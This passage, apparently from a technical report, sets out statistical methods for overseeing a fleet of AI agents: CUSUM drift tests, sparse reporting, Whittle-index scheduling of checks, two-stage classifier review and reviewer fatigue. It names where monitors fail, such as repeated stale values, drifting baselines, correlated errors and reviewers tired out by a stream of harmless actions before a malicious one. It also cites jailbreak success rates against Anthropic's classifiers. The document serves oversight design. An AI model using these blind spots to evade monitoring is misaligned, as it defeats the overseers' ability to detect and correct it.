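Without the floor at zero, the total would be near −1,100 after a healthy year, and a drifting agent would take another year to bring it back to zero. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2014) recounts the proofs that no other test with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay, provided the observations are independent and both distributions are known.

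A threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired false-alarm interval is always high enough. Since the total climbs by the evidence gained per hour once drift begins,

detection delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) / evidence gained per hour.

If the overseer accepts one false alarm a week (168 hours), the threshold is 5.12 and the delay is 5.12 / 0.125, or about 41 hours. Because the threshold is the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, doubling that interval adds only five and a half hours to the delay.

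The formula overestimates how often false alarms occur. At a threshold of 5.12, it predicts one a week, but they would come about every 14 weeks. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Moustakides, 2012) gives exact expressions for a continuously moving score. With these, the delay is about 18 hours if the overseer lowers the threshold until false alarms come weekly. The simple formula is good enough for comparing most methods, so the figures below use it.

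### One agent, a few agents or the whole fleet

An overseer who ran the weekly test on each of 10,000 agents could get up to 10,000 false alarms a week. To limit the whole fleet to one a week, each test may raise a false alarm only once in 1.68 million hours. This raises the threshold to 14.3, and flagging a drifting agent then takes about 115 hours, not quite three times as long as when watching a single agent.

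Alternatively, the overseer can run a single test on the fleet's average, which is more powerful when many agents drift together. The sum of 10,000 independent hourly changes has a standard deviation of 100, and k drifting agents add 0.5k to it, so

evidence gained per hour = (0.5k)² / (2 × 10,000) = k² / 80,000.

The evidence grows with the square of the number of drifting agents. The figures in the table are for approaches that each raise one false alarm a week, with the fleet-average test tuned to the right number of agents.

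| Drifting agents | Share of fleet | Fleet-average test | First alarm from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 410,000 hours | 115 hours |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4,100 hours | about 60 hours |
| 100 | 1% | 41 hours | about 45 hours |
| 1,000 | 10% | 25 minutes | about 35 hours |
| 10,000 | 100% | under 2 minutes | about 30 hours |

Separate tests also detect drift sooner as more agents drift, because individual detection delays vary by about 43 hours in either direction and the earliest alarm alerts the overseer. The two approaches are equally fast when roughly 1% of the fleet is drifting.

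The figure of 4,100 hours can't be literally true of a test that raises a false alarm every week, because about two dozen false alarms would come first. At that setting, the fleet-average test would raise an alarm about every 168 hours with no drift and after about 114 hours with ten agents drifting, so an alarm would barely help distinguish the two cases. The entry for full common drift is also optimistic, because the overseer has to receive the average first. If relays report whenever their local average moves by 0.1, a drift of 0.5 an hour could take up to about 12 minutes to reach the overseer.

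An overseer who doesn't know how many agents will drift can run both kinds of test and allow one false alarm every two weeks from each kind. This adds about five and a half hours to the delay in detecting drift in a single agent, and far less when many agents share a large drift.

Other schemes aim at the range between the two. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2012) describes a proposal by the statistician Yajun Mei to add up the individual CUSUM totals. If software updates the totals after every decision, a healthy agent's total averages about 1, so the fleet's sum stays near 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Ten drifting agents together add 1.25 an hour, so they take about 160 hours to raise the sum by two standard deviations. In the same time, the total movement of the fleet's scores would have risen by only 0.6 of a standard deviation.

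Most of the noise in that sum comes from the 9,990 agents that are not drifting. Xie and Siegmund suppress it by treating each stream as affected with only a small probability p, so that an agent's contribution is roughly

ln(1 − p + p × likelihood ratio).

With p = 0.001, an agent whose record is twice as likely under drift adds 0.001, while one whose record is 22,000 times as likely adds 3.1. In simulations, this procedure was more efficient than Mei's scheme, which sums CUSUM totals. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) attributes the difference to Mei's scheme not using the fact that all the affected sensors change at the same moment. The advantage would probably shrink in a fleet whose agents start drifting on different days.

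*Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) describes Xie and Siegmund's procedure as needing too much computing and memory for very many streams, and proposes sums of local statistics that need less. One simple version adds up only the part of each CUSUM total above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4.6, about 100 healthy agents exceed it at any moment, and the sum of their excesses has a standard deviation of only 14. Ten drifting agents then raise the sum by two standard deviations after about 60 hours instead of 160.

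### Held values and moving baselines

All these delays assume that the overseer learns every hour's change. Between reports it has only the last reported state, and software that expects hourly input may enter that state again. Suppose an agent's last report showed a rise of 1.5 over the previous hour, which happens to a healthy agent about 7% of the time. That report adds 0.625 to the test's total. If the link then fails and the software enters the same rise every hour, the total passes the threshold of 5.12 after nine hours, and the test raises an alarm based on one ordinary observation.

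Repeating the last reported value can also hide drift. If the last report showed no change, each hourly repetition subtracts 0.125 from the test's total, so a total of 4 built up from real evidence falls to zero in 32 hours. A test on refusal rate or cost per task has the same weakness, because a dashboard normally keeps displaying the last figure it received.

The remedy is to update the test only when a report arrives and to score the whole interval at once. For a net change of X over T hours,

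ℓ = 0.5X − 0.125T.

A rise of 1 counts as 0.375 if it took one hour and as 0 if it took four. The overseer therefore needs to know when the agent generated each report, or at least how long after the previous one.

Choosing the wrong baseline can also hide drift. Under send-on-delta with δ = 1, each report differs from the previous one by about 1 whether or not the agent is drifting, so an overseer who checks only the size of the latest step will never detect drift. Drift shows up in the proportion of upward steps, which rises from 50% to 73%, and in the agent's distance from its starting point. After 41 hours, a drifting agent has moved by about 20 on average, whereas a healthy one has typically moved by 6.

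Software that keeps re-estimating what is normal eventually treats steady drift as normal. If its baseline is the average hourly change over the past week, then after a metric has risen by 0.5 an hour for a week, it treats that rise as normal. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a moving comparison to detect changes in commercial language models. It compares two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, then compares the difference with the previous 100 such differences. This works when a provider swaps one model for another overnight. But if a refusal rate crept from 2% to 4% over six months, it would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a day, which a moving comparison could easily miss.

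Drift is a departure from approved behaviour, so the baseline should be set at approval and stay fixed until somebody approves a new one. However, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites a warning, from work on control charts for multi-agent systems, that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. An agent that is supposed to improve with experience will eventually set off the alarm by improving. The overseer can then inspect the agent and adopt a new baseline, but should keep the old one, because a series of small approvals can add up to a large change that nobody would have approved at once.

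### What a sparse report has to contain

Sending reports only when a value changes loses little evidence about drift. The next table shows how long it takes to flag one drifting agent among 10,000, with about one message per agent per hour in every row.

| What the overseer receives | Evidence per hour | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score every hour | 0.125 | 115 hours |
| Send-on-delta with exact score and time | 0.125 | 115 hours, plus the wait for the next report |
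| Send-on-delta with direction only | 0.120 | 119 hours |
| Every hour, direction only | 0.075 | 190 hours |
| Send-on-delta, number of reports only | 0.005 | about 2,900 hours |

When reports give exact values and times, the only disadvantage of sparse reporting for detecting drift is the wait for the next report, which averages less than an hour. This is because, for a random walk with constant volatility, the path between two reports contains no further information about steady drift.

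The direction of each change is nearly as informative as its exact value, because the threshold fixes the size of the change. An upward report scores ln(0.73 / 0.5) = 0.38 and a downward one scores −0.62. The same bit is less informative when reports follow a fixed schedule, because "up" could then mean a rise of 0.01 or 2.

Counting reports is almost useless for detecting drift, because drift produces more upward reports but fewer downward ones. The total rises by only 8%, from 1 an hour to 1.08. Doubling the volatility σ, by contrast, quadruples the count. An overseer who sees only the count could easily mistake an erratic agent for a drifting one and miss an agent that is drifting.

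In Fellouris and Moustakides's detection method, each sensor tracks its own log-likelihood ratio. Whenever the ratio has moved by a set amount Δ since the last message, the sensor sends one bit to report whether it went up or down. The centre runs a CUSUM on those bits. In the invented fleet with Δ = 0.5, each uneventful hour is evidence against drift and lowers the ratio, so an agent whose score did not move at all would still send a "down" message every four hours, which would also serve as a slow heartbeat.

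Fellouris and Moustakides proved that with K sensors and continuous monitoring, the method requires at most 4KΔ more evidence than a test with all the data, however rare false alarms have to be. With Δ = 0.5, that is at most 16 hours of extra delay when one agent in the fleet drifts, which is tolerable next to 115 hours. The limit is also 16 hours when all 10,000 agents drift, but a test with all the data would then finish within minutes, so the limit guarantees very little. In practice, a score moves in steps and overshoots the threshold, so a one-bit message loses some information. Fellouris and Moustakides recover most of it with messages of two or three bits.

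### Running the test beside the agent

The overseer can save more messages by having software beside each agent decide which observations to send, a method engineers call censoring. Ren and colleagues studied a sensor with no memory, which judges each observation on its own. They proved that when the time between false alarms is long, the best rule uses the whole message allowance and withholds only observations whose likelihood ratio falls within a single interval. The sensor therefore sends only observations that are strong evidence for or against drift.

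When agents report only large changes, silence is also evidence. Suppose each agent in the invented fleet reports an hourly change only if it is a rise of more than 1.28. A healthy agent is silent in 90% of hours and a drifting one in 78%, so each silent hour adds ln(0.78 / 0.90), or about −0.14, to the agent's drift score. A drifting agent's score still rises by an average of 0.065 an hour, about half as fast as with full reporting, using a tenth of the messages. Flagging one drifting agent among 10,000 takes about 220 hours, compared with about 1,150 if agents sent a random tenth of their observations.

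Ren, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks*, make the reporting rule depend on how much evidence of a change has accumulated. While the central CUSUM total is low, the sensors send only their most informative observations. Once it passes an intermediate level, the centre tells them to send everything. The total is low most of the time when nothing is wrong, so average traffic stays small. Ren and colleagues proved that, for any message allowance, the ratio of the detection delay to that of a test with all the data approaches one as false alarms become rarer.

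The simulations used three sensors whose readings shifted by half a standard deviation, with a false alarm every 10,000 steps. Sending 40% of the data added about 1.2 steps of delay in one comparison, and sending 10% added seven in another. The delay with all the data was about 19 steps according to the exact formulas, so a 90% cut in messages lengthened it by roughly a third. But all three sensors changed at once, and the limit on messages applied only before the change. If a whole fleet drifted together, every agent would start sending all its data at the same time and fill the channel.

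*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) introduces a test that reduces the number of observations as well as messages. The test skips some observations after a run of evidence against change, skipping more when that evidence is stronger. In the paper's numerical results, it did substantially better than skipping a fixed fraction of observations. This could help a fleet in which a second AI model has to score each agent's behaviour, because scoring may use more resources than sending the message.

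*Data-Efficient Quickest Outlying Sequence Detection in Sensor Networks* (2014) covers the case of many sensors. Each sensor runs the test and transmits its running total only when that total exceeds a threshold. The centre raises an alarm based on either the largest total or the sum of the totals it receives. With a threshold of 4.6, about 1% of healthy agents in the invented fleet would be above it at any time, so hourly updates would use about 100 messages an hour out of a budget of 10,000. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) is a companion paper in which sensors send only an occasional single bit, and the method still matches a centralised CUSUM to first order.

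"First order" means that the ratio of the two delays approaches one as false alarms become extremely rare, so it is a weak guarantee for an overseer who accepts one false alarm a week. Fellouris and Moustakides make this point about another of Mei's rules, which raises an alarm only when every sensor's total is high at once. That rule is first-order optimal, but with many sensors it can do worse than methods that are not.

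Software running alongside an AI agent usually has memory and computing power to spare, unlike the sensors in Ren's first paper, so it can run the complete test on every decision and send almost nothing until the test's total is high. This is the best use of a small reporting budget if the aim is to catch individual drifting agents. The overseer still needs the fleet's average to detect drift shared across the fleet, and regular heartbeat messages to confirm that the tests are running.

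### What is known about drift in language-model agents

The best evidence of drift in deployed systems concerns the models that agents run on. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites an early finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months. A study of commercial models that compared adjacent time windows covered 10 providers and 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers use a model. It queried each endpoint every hour for more than four months, collected over 1.7 million responses and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The researchers had no independent record of when the models changed, so they flagged only differences that were large both in absolute terms and relative to what was normal for that endpoint.

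These changes would appear across a fleet as common drift, and the organisation that runs it might not be told. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect them. The method finds prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next words, because a tiny change in the model can alter which one it favours. It needs only the model's ordinary output, but matched the accuracy of methods that see more of the model's workings. It did so at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best output-only method. An overseer could run such prompts centrally, without using any of the agents' reporting budget. The overseer would learn that a model had changed, but not whether the agents now behaved worse.

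Agents can also drift while their model stays the same. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) points out that an agent that keeps memories between tasks is not the same test subject from week to week. Test results can therefore go out of date without anybody changing the system. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found 14 that were mainly about validity over time, compared with 105 on behaviour.

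The most detailed numbers come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which simulated 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance and combined 12 measures into a single stability index. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. The agents' behaviour and the human interventions were simulated too, so the results follow from Rath's assumptions about drift and don't show how often it happens in practice.

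The onset figure is also questionable as a measurement. The index uses windows of 50 interactions, so it can't be fully computed before interaction 50. A quarter of the simulated workflows crossed the drift threshold by interaction 52, almost as early as the method allows. Each workflow's baseline was its first 20 interactions, which would be too few to estimate even a refusal rate.

Readers can easily mistake simulated figures for measurements once other papers repeat them. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) cites Rath's 73 interactions under the heading "Anchoring to observed data" to support a claim that unmanaged agents cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. Marín and Chaudhary mention that Rath simulated the workflows, but they have no measurements of their own. An overseer should not set alarm levels or checking intervals from either paper.

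Results from an experiment with real models are less encouraging for detection. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced scheduled drift into long dialogues, tuned its alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini, and then applied them unchanged to two other models.

| Rule | Model | Drifting dialogues detected | False alarms in stable dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, within 33 turns | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | – |
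| CUSUM, within 33 turns | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | – |
| Simple threshold on a label-free measure | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Simple threshold on a label-free measure | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

Part of the trouble was the monitor's design. It could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first scheduled change came at turn 34. Ordinary dialogues posed a deeper problem, because performance declined from the first turn as the history built up, so even the reference period contained drift. The numbers are small and come from dialogues rather than agents using tools. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* does apply CUSUM alarms to agents, and fits them to healthy runs only, so it needs no labelled examples of failure. For an agent with growing memory, such a baseline should probably record how behaviour normally changes during a task, not just how it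 begins.

### Where independence and known drift fail

The delay formula assumes independent observations, but agents' observations are rarely independent. Xie describes a deployed language model as a process in which each prompt, response and piece of feedback affects later ones, and recommends testing for a change in behaviour given what came before. If a third of each hourly change in an agent's score carries over into the next hour, the variance over long periods is double what the test assumes. With the threshold of 14.3, the fleet would then produce a false alarm every few hours instead of every 14 weeks.

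Dependence between agents mainly weakens the fleet-average test. As with estimates of the fleet's average, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the noise about ten times larger. Once the overseer allows for that, drift in 1% of the fleet takes about 4,100 hours to detect instead of 41, so the test can't detect it in practice. Drift in the whole fleet still takes only 25 minutes. Using several models may not prevent this problem, since *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to make correlated errors. Subtracting the fleet's average change from each agent's change removes the shared movement from the tests of individual agents, but it also removes common drift, which the overseer then has to test for separately.

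The formula also assumes that the overseer knows how fast a drifting agent will drift. If the true drift is μ, a test designed for 0.5 gains an average of

0.5μ − 0.125

an hour. This is zero at μ = 0.25 and negative below it. An agent drifting at 0.2 an hour pushes the total down on average, and only a lucky run of rises will set off the alarm, after something like 3,000 hours. A test designed for 0.2 would take about 700. *Many Steps into One* notes that a badly mismatched CUSUM can even have a delay longer than its false-alarm interval.

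Designing the test for the smallest drift worth catching avoids this problem but delays detection of larger drifts. The test designed for a drift of 0.2 takes about 180 hours to flag a drift of 0.5, compared with 115 hours for the test designed for 0.5. Running both tests alongside each agent takes little computing, and almost no bandwidth if they send only alarms.

The overseer often doesn't know the distribution of reports before or after a drift. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical tests are impractical for text from generative models, because the tests require a known or simple distribution before the change. It proposes software that places imaginary bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets would be fair if the claim were true, and the software learns from past data which ones to place. If nothing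 has changed, the chance that a single run of bets ever multiplies the stake by 100 is at most 1%, so a large gain is good evidence of change. This limit holds even if the software guesses the form of the drift wrongly, but bad guesses make the winnings grow more slowly, which delays detection.

Another option is to train a model on examples of the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) did this to detect when a language model starts inventing facts within an answer. Counting only the cases caught, its learned version of CUSUM raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after the start, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. This approach needs many labelled examples. A fleet's overseer may have them for familiar faults such as runaway loops, but is unlikely to have any for new kinds of drift.

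## Deciding which agents to check directly

A drift test uses only what agents report, so it can't detect misbehaviour that leaves the reported state unchanged. In a direct check, the overseer reads the transcript, the files the agent changed and the permissions it holds. The check also shows whether the reported state was accurate, which further reports can't do if the software that produces them is faulty.

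But the overseer of the invented fleet has only 100 checks an hour for 10,000 agents and has to decide how to divide them.

### Rotation and the square-root rule

Under strict rotation, the overseer checks each agent every 100 hours. If an agent goes wrong at a random moment, the next check comes 50 hours later on average, by which time the agent has made about 2,250 decisions. Choosing agents at random doubles the average wait to 100 hours, with a 37% chance of a wait longer than that, but agents cannot predict when they will be checked, which helps against false reports. These figures assume that a check always finds the fault. If it does so only half the time, the average time to find the fault under rotation rises from 50 hours to 150.

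Rotation treats all agents alike, although some can do far more harm. Let wᵢ be the weight of agent i, and let Tᵢ be the number of hours between checks on it. The time since its last check then averages Tᵢ/2, so the overseer wants to minimise

Σ wᵢTᵢ / 2, subject to Σ 1/Tᵢ = 100.

Lengthening Tᵢ by a small amount adds cost in proportion to wᵢ and frees checks in proportion to 1/Tᵢ². At the best division, the cost per freed check is the same for every agent. So wᵢTᵢ² is constant, and

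checks per hour on agent i are proportional to √wᵢ.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents handle payments and have a weight of 100 each, while the others have a weight of 1 each. The square roots of these weights are 10 and 1, and they add up to 10,900 across the fleet.

| How the overseer divides the checks | Interval for the 100 payment agents | Interval for the other 9,900 | Weighted average age |
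|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 hours | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| In proportion to weight | 2 hours | 199 hours | 50 hours |
| In proportion to the square root of weight | 10.9 hours | 109 hours | 30 hours |

The square-root rule gives the payment agents nine checks an hour instead of one, which barely affects the rest and cuts the weighted average age by about 40%. Dividing checks in proportion to weight gains nothing over plain rotation, whatever the weights are. In this fleet, it gives half the checks to 1% of the agents, and the longer gaps between checks on the others exactly cancel the benefit.

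The rule assumes that harm grows steadily with the time since the last check. If it grows with the square of that time, the same calculation gives a cube root, and the payment agents get a check every 22 hours instead of every 11. Checks are then spread more evenly across agents because very long gaps are more dangerous.

### Putting a price on a check

A fixed timetable does not use what the overseer has learned since the last check. If agents in the invented fleet fail once per 1,000 hours and send no heartbeats, an agent that has been silent for eight hours has probably failed. Checking each agent after eight silent hours takes about 11 checks an hour, ten of which find failures. The remaining 89 checks an hour still cover the whole fleet every 112 hours. Checking after five silent hours would find the same ten failures three hours sooner, but would take 37 checks an hour.

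Mathematicians call the general problem a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses which machines to play. The problem is restless if the machines change even when no one plays them, as agents do when no one checks them. An exact solution is impractical to compute for a large fleet because each added agent multiplies the number of combined states. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed giving each agent its own score, now called the Whittle index, and always choosing those with the highest scores.

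To find the index, the overseer imagines that each check carries a penalty, instead of the number of checks being limited. It can then consider each agent separately. An agent's index is the penalty at which checking it stops being worthwhile. The following calculation, for an agent that is either on task or off task, adapts a model from *Minimizing the Age of Incorrect Information for Real-time Tracking* (Kriouile and Assaad, 2021).

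1. Each hour, the agent switches state with probability r. The chance that the overseer's record is wrong k hours after a check is c(k) = ½ × [1 − (1 − 2r)ᵏ]. It starts at r and levels off at ½, where the record is no better than a coin toss.
2. If the overseer checks every n hours at a price of λ, the average cost per hour is [c(1) + … + c(n) + λ] / n.
3. Waiting one more hour lowers that average if λ is greater than W(n) = n × c(n + 1) − [c(1) + … + c(n)]. So W(n) is the index of an agent last checked n hours ago.
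4. Each hour, software looks up the index of every agent, and the overseer checks the 100 highest.

If c(k) equalled k, the index would be n(n + 1)/2, which matches Kriouile and Assaad's formula for the age of information over a perfect link. Multiplying this index by an agent's weight w and keeping the product equal across agents gives intervals proportional to 1/√w, which is the square-root rule.

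| Hours since the last check | Index if r = 0.1% | Index if r = 1% | Index if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 14.8 | 2.0 |

Soon after a check, the most changeable agent has the highest index. But its index never rises above 2, because a check on it is out of date within a few hours. In a fleet of 9,000 agents with r = 1% and 1,000 with r = 10%, the overseer would check each of the steadier agents every 90 hours and never check the 1,000 more changeable ones.

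That makes sense only if checks are meant only to keep records accurate. The overseer most needs to find the agents that keep going off task. Changing the model so that each check puts the agent back on task doesn't help, because the agent would soon go off task again and the formula would still leave it unchecked. The overseer should withdraw such an agent, but the model doesn't include that option. An overseer who uses an index should therefore check every agent at least occasionally, whatever its score.

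### When the index exists and what it guarantees

The index is well defined only if raising the penalty for checking never makes a check worthwhile when it wasn't before, a property called indexability. Kriouile and Assaad proved indexability for agents with any number of states, provided that an agent is equally likely to move to each of the other states and at least as likely to stay in its current state as to move to any one of them.

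Real agents are less regular. An agent that is waiting for approval will probably go back to work, while a crashed one stays crashed. Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani (2026), in *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources*, allow any pattern of moves between states, and prove that the index exists if

γ ≤ 1 / (1 + s).

Here s is the probability that a check succeeds, and γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a loss in the next period relative to the same loss now. If checks always succeed, γ can be at most 0.5. With hourly periods, a loss ten hours away would then count for only about a thousandth of its size, which is too little for an overseer who returns to an agent after 100 hours. The index may still exist for larger γ, but the overseer would have to verify that for its own agents.

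For large fleets, the main result is a 1990 proof by Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss. They showed that as the number of identical, independent agents grows, and the number of checks grows in proportion, the index's average performance per agent approaches the best possible. This holds if the proportion of agents in each state settles to the same values from any starting point. They also found an example in which the proportions don't settle, although their numerical work suggested that such cases are rare and the loss in performance is small. Their proof doesn't cover agents that all change together after a model update.

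### Results from simulated polling

The same method works with measures other than the chance of error. Kriouile and Assaad used the expected age of incorrect information. For the three agents in the table, the resulting index after 100 hours would be about 310, 1,200 and 65, so the most changeable agent still ranks last.

They compared this index with one based only on the age of information, in simulations with two classes of source. In one scenario, both classes had equally reliable links, but sources in one class had ten states and stayed in the same state 55% of the time, while those in the other had three states and stayed in the same state 40% of the time. The age-based index can't distinguish these classes. The index based on incorrect information achieved a lower average age of incorrect information in both scenarios, as expected if the overseer knows how each source behaves.

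Zanni and colleagues studied polling, in which the monitor receives information only when it requests it. They proved that the monitor needs to store only the last state it saw and how long ago that was. Its best estimate can change as time passes, even without new information, because an agent last seen waiting for approval is probably working again a few hours later. Over a reliable link, the best policy for a single agent is a short table with one waiting time for each last-seen state. Over an unreliable link, the monitor can wait for the listed time and then keep polling until it gets a reply. In simulations of three sources with five states each, this method performed within 0.1% of the optimum.

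The paper also reports a simulation of nine sources, of which the monitor could poll two at a time. With γ = 0.55, which satisfies the condition guaranteeing that the Whittle index exists, the index reduced costs by 25% compared with random polling. With γ = 0.9, where the index was not guaranteed to exist, an approximate version reduced costs by 38%.

However, random polling is a weak baseline. It leaves some sources unpolled for long stretches by chance, so polling them in rotation might have achieved part of the saving. The monitor could also poll 22% of the sources in each period, compared with 1% of agents an hour in the invented fleet. It also had the exact probability of every move between states, which an overseer would have to estimate from a few checks per agent per month.

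Polling models also leave out what the overseer can learn from silence. While an agent's reporter works, the overseer can already infer from silence a limit on how far the agent's score has moved, so checking the agent reveals little more about the score. Checks are more useful for finding broken reporters and behaviour that the score doesn't measure, so an index should use the probabilities of these.

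### Following one agent while looking for a change

Sometimes the overseer can see a problem only while it is watching, for instance if an agent keeps no transcript. It then has to decide whether to stay with an agent that looks slightly suspicious or move on. Qunzhi Xu, Yajun Mei and George Moustakides studied this choice in 2021 for an observer who can watch only one of several streams at a time. Their observer runs a CUSUM test on the current stream and moves to the next only when the test's running total falls to zero. They proved that, for a fixed number of streams, the detection delay exceeds that of a test with all the data by at most a constant, however rare false alarms must be.

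That constant can be very large. Suppose each of the invented fleet's 100 hourly checks follows one agent at a time in its own group of 100, and reveals only the latest hour's change in score. The overseer then checks a healthy agent for about 3.3 hours on average before moving on, so getting through the group takes about 330 hours. When the overseer reaches an agent drifting at 0.5 an hour, there is only a 31% chance that the test's total stays above zero. On average, the overseer would take nearly 900 hours to settle on the drifting agent. Software beside each agent could flag the same drift in about 115 hours, so direct checks are better for confirming an alarm of this kind than for searching for gentle drift.

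### A cheap test for everything and a costly one for what it flags

Software can examine every decision in a large fleet if the first test uses little enough compute. In two-stage review, a light test covers every decision, and a second test that uses more compute examines only the decisions the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to face-detection research by Viola and Jones in 2001, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected most of the image, leaving the ambiguous parts for later layers.

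Suppose that one in 10,000 of the hypothetical fleet's decisions is harmful, or 45 of the 450,000 it makes each hour. The less intensive test catches 90% of these, the more intensive test catches 95%, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless decisions.

| Method | Harmful decisions flagged per hour | Harmless decisions flagged per hour | Costly reviews per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test only | 40.5 | 4,500 | 0 |
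| Costly test on everything | 42.8 | 4,500 | 450,000 |
| Two-stage review | 38.5 | 45 | 4,540 |

Two-stage review needs only 1% as many costly reviews, and nearly half of its final flags are real problems. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but the second, costly test will often wrongly flag the same decisions as the first. If it repeats 20% of the first test's false flags instead of 1%, the overseer gets 900 false flags an hour instead of 45.

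Following up flags also leaves fewer direct checks for other uses. Checking all 84 flags an hour, plus the 11 agents that have been silent for eight hours, would leave about six checks an hour for the rotation. Each agent would then wait about ten weeks for a routine check.

The second test checks only the decisions that the first one flags, so it can't catch the 4.5 harmful decisions an hour that the first one misses in this example. By sampling 50 unflagged decisions an hour at random, the overseer would find one of these misses only about every 12 weeks.

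One way to reduce the misses is to send borderline cases for a further check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that passes a case to the next stage if its score falls within a set margin of the cutoff. A wider margin sends more cases on, which takes more processing time but can reduce misses. In four of the domains tested, including hate speech and personal data, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 hardly changed accuracy. For toxic language, whose cutoff was far from the middle of the scale, the wider margin sent most cases to the last and slowest stage, and the average time per case rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds. The overseer should therefore check how a margin interacts with the cutoff before relying on it to limit processing time.

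Anthropic used two-stage review to cut the overhead of its constitutional classifiers from about 23% to about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that also reviews how AI companies screen traffic, that system used one classifier to screen what users sent to Claude and another to screen Claude's answers. It cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) from 86% to 4.4%. For the later system, *Exstill* cites Anthropic and a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The 1% overhead is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The later system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

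Both overhead figures are for screening prompts and answers, so the 1% isn't an estimate for monitoring agents, which may cause harm through a sequence of tool calls that each look harmless. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors for signs of misalignment in all tool-using work its Astra model does outside the company, and that OpenAI describes the computing power this takes as significant.

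A first stage uses the least compute when it produces a score without generating any text. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates overhead from the number of tokens each classifier processes and generates. Its trained output classifier generates none, while a model that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict generates a variable number. An activation probe, a small classifier that takes the monitored model's internal signals as input, can use even less compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites several studies that use one as the first stage. But an overseer who rents a model from another company usually can't see the model's internal signals.

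### The limits of a human reviewer

In the example, two stages of software still leave about 14,000 flags a week, far more than a few people can read carefully. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending people more cases can make a system less safe, because tired reviewers approve things they should stop.

Turan labelled 125 proposed coding-agent actions as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Most were deliberately hard to judge. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated guard escalated those above a cutoff to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first C cases. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%.

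| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. No human reviewers took part, and the formula has no term for rest. The direction of the result is plausible, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to a real fleet. About two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, so a good guard had to escalate a similar share. In a fleet where only one decision in 10,000 is harmful, the safest share to escalate is probably far smaller.

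The study also found that AI personas with different attitudes to risk disagreed about which actions were risky. When three personas labelled the same actions, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One called 87 actions safe, while another called only 45 safe. Two reviewers with different standards could therefore give an overseer quite different reports on the same fleet.

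An attacker could deliberately tire a reviewer by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let a malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 26% let none through until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

Agents can also ask for attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can supply it. An agent can search its records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

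Wang and colleagues proved that no method that scores each task separately can always pick the right question for a person to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is a third task whose agent has no chance of finding the answer, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, because it will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third. The Whittle index also scores each agent separately, so it can't account for how other tasks affect the choice.

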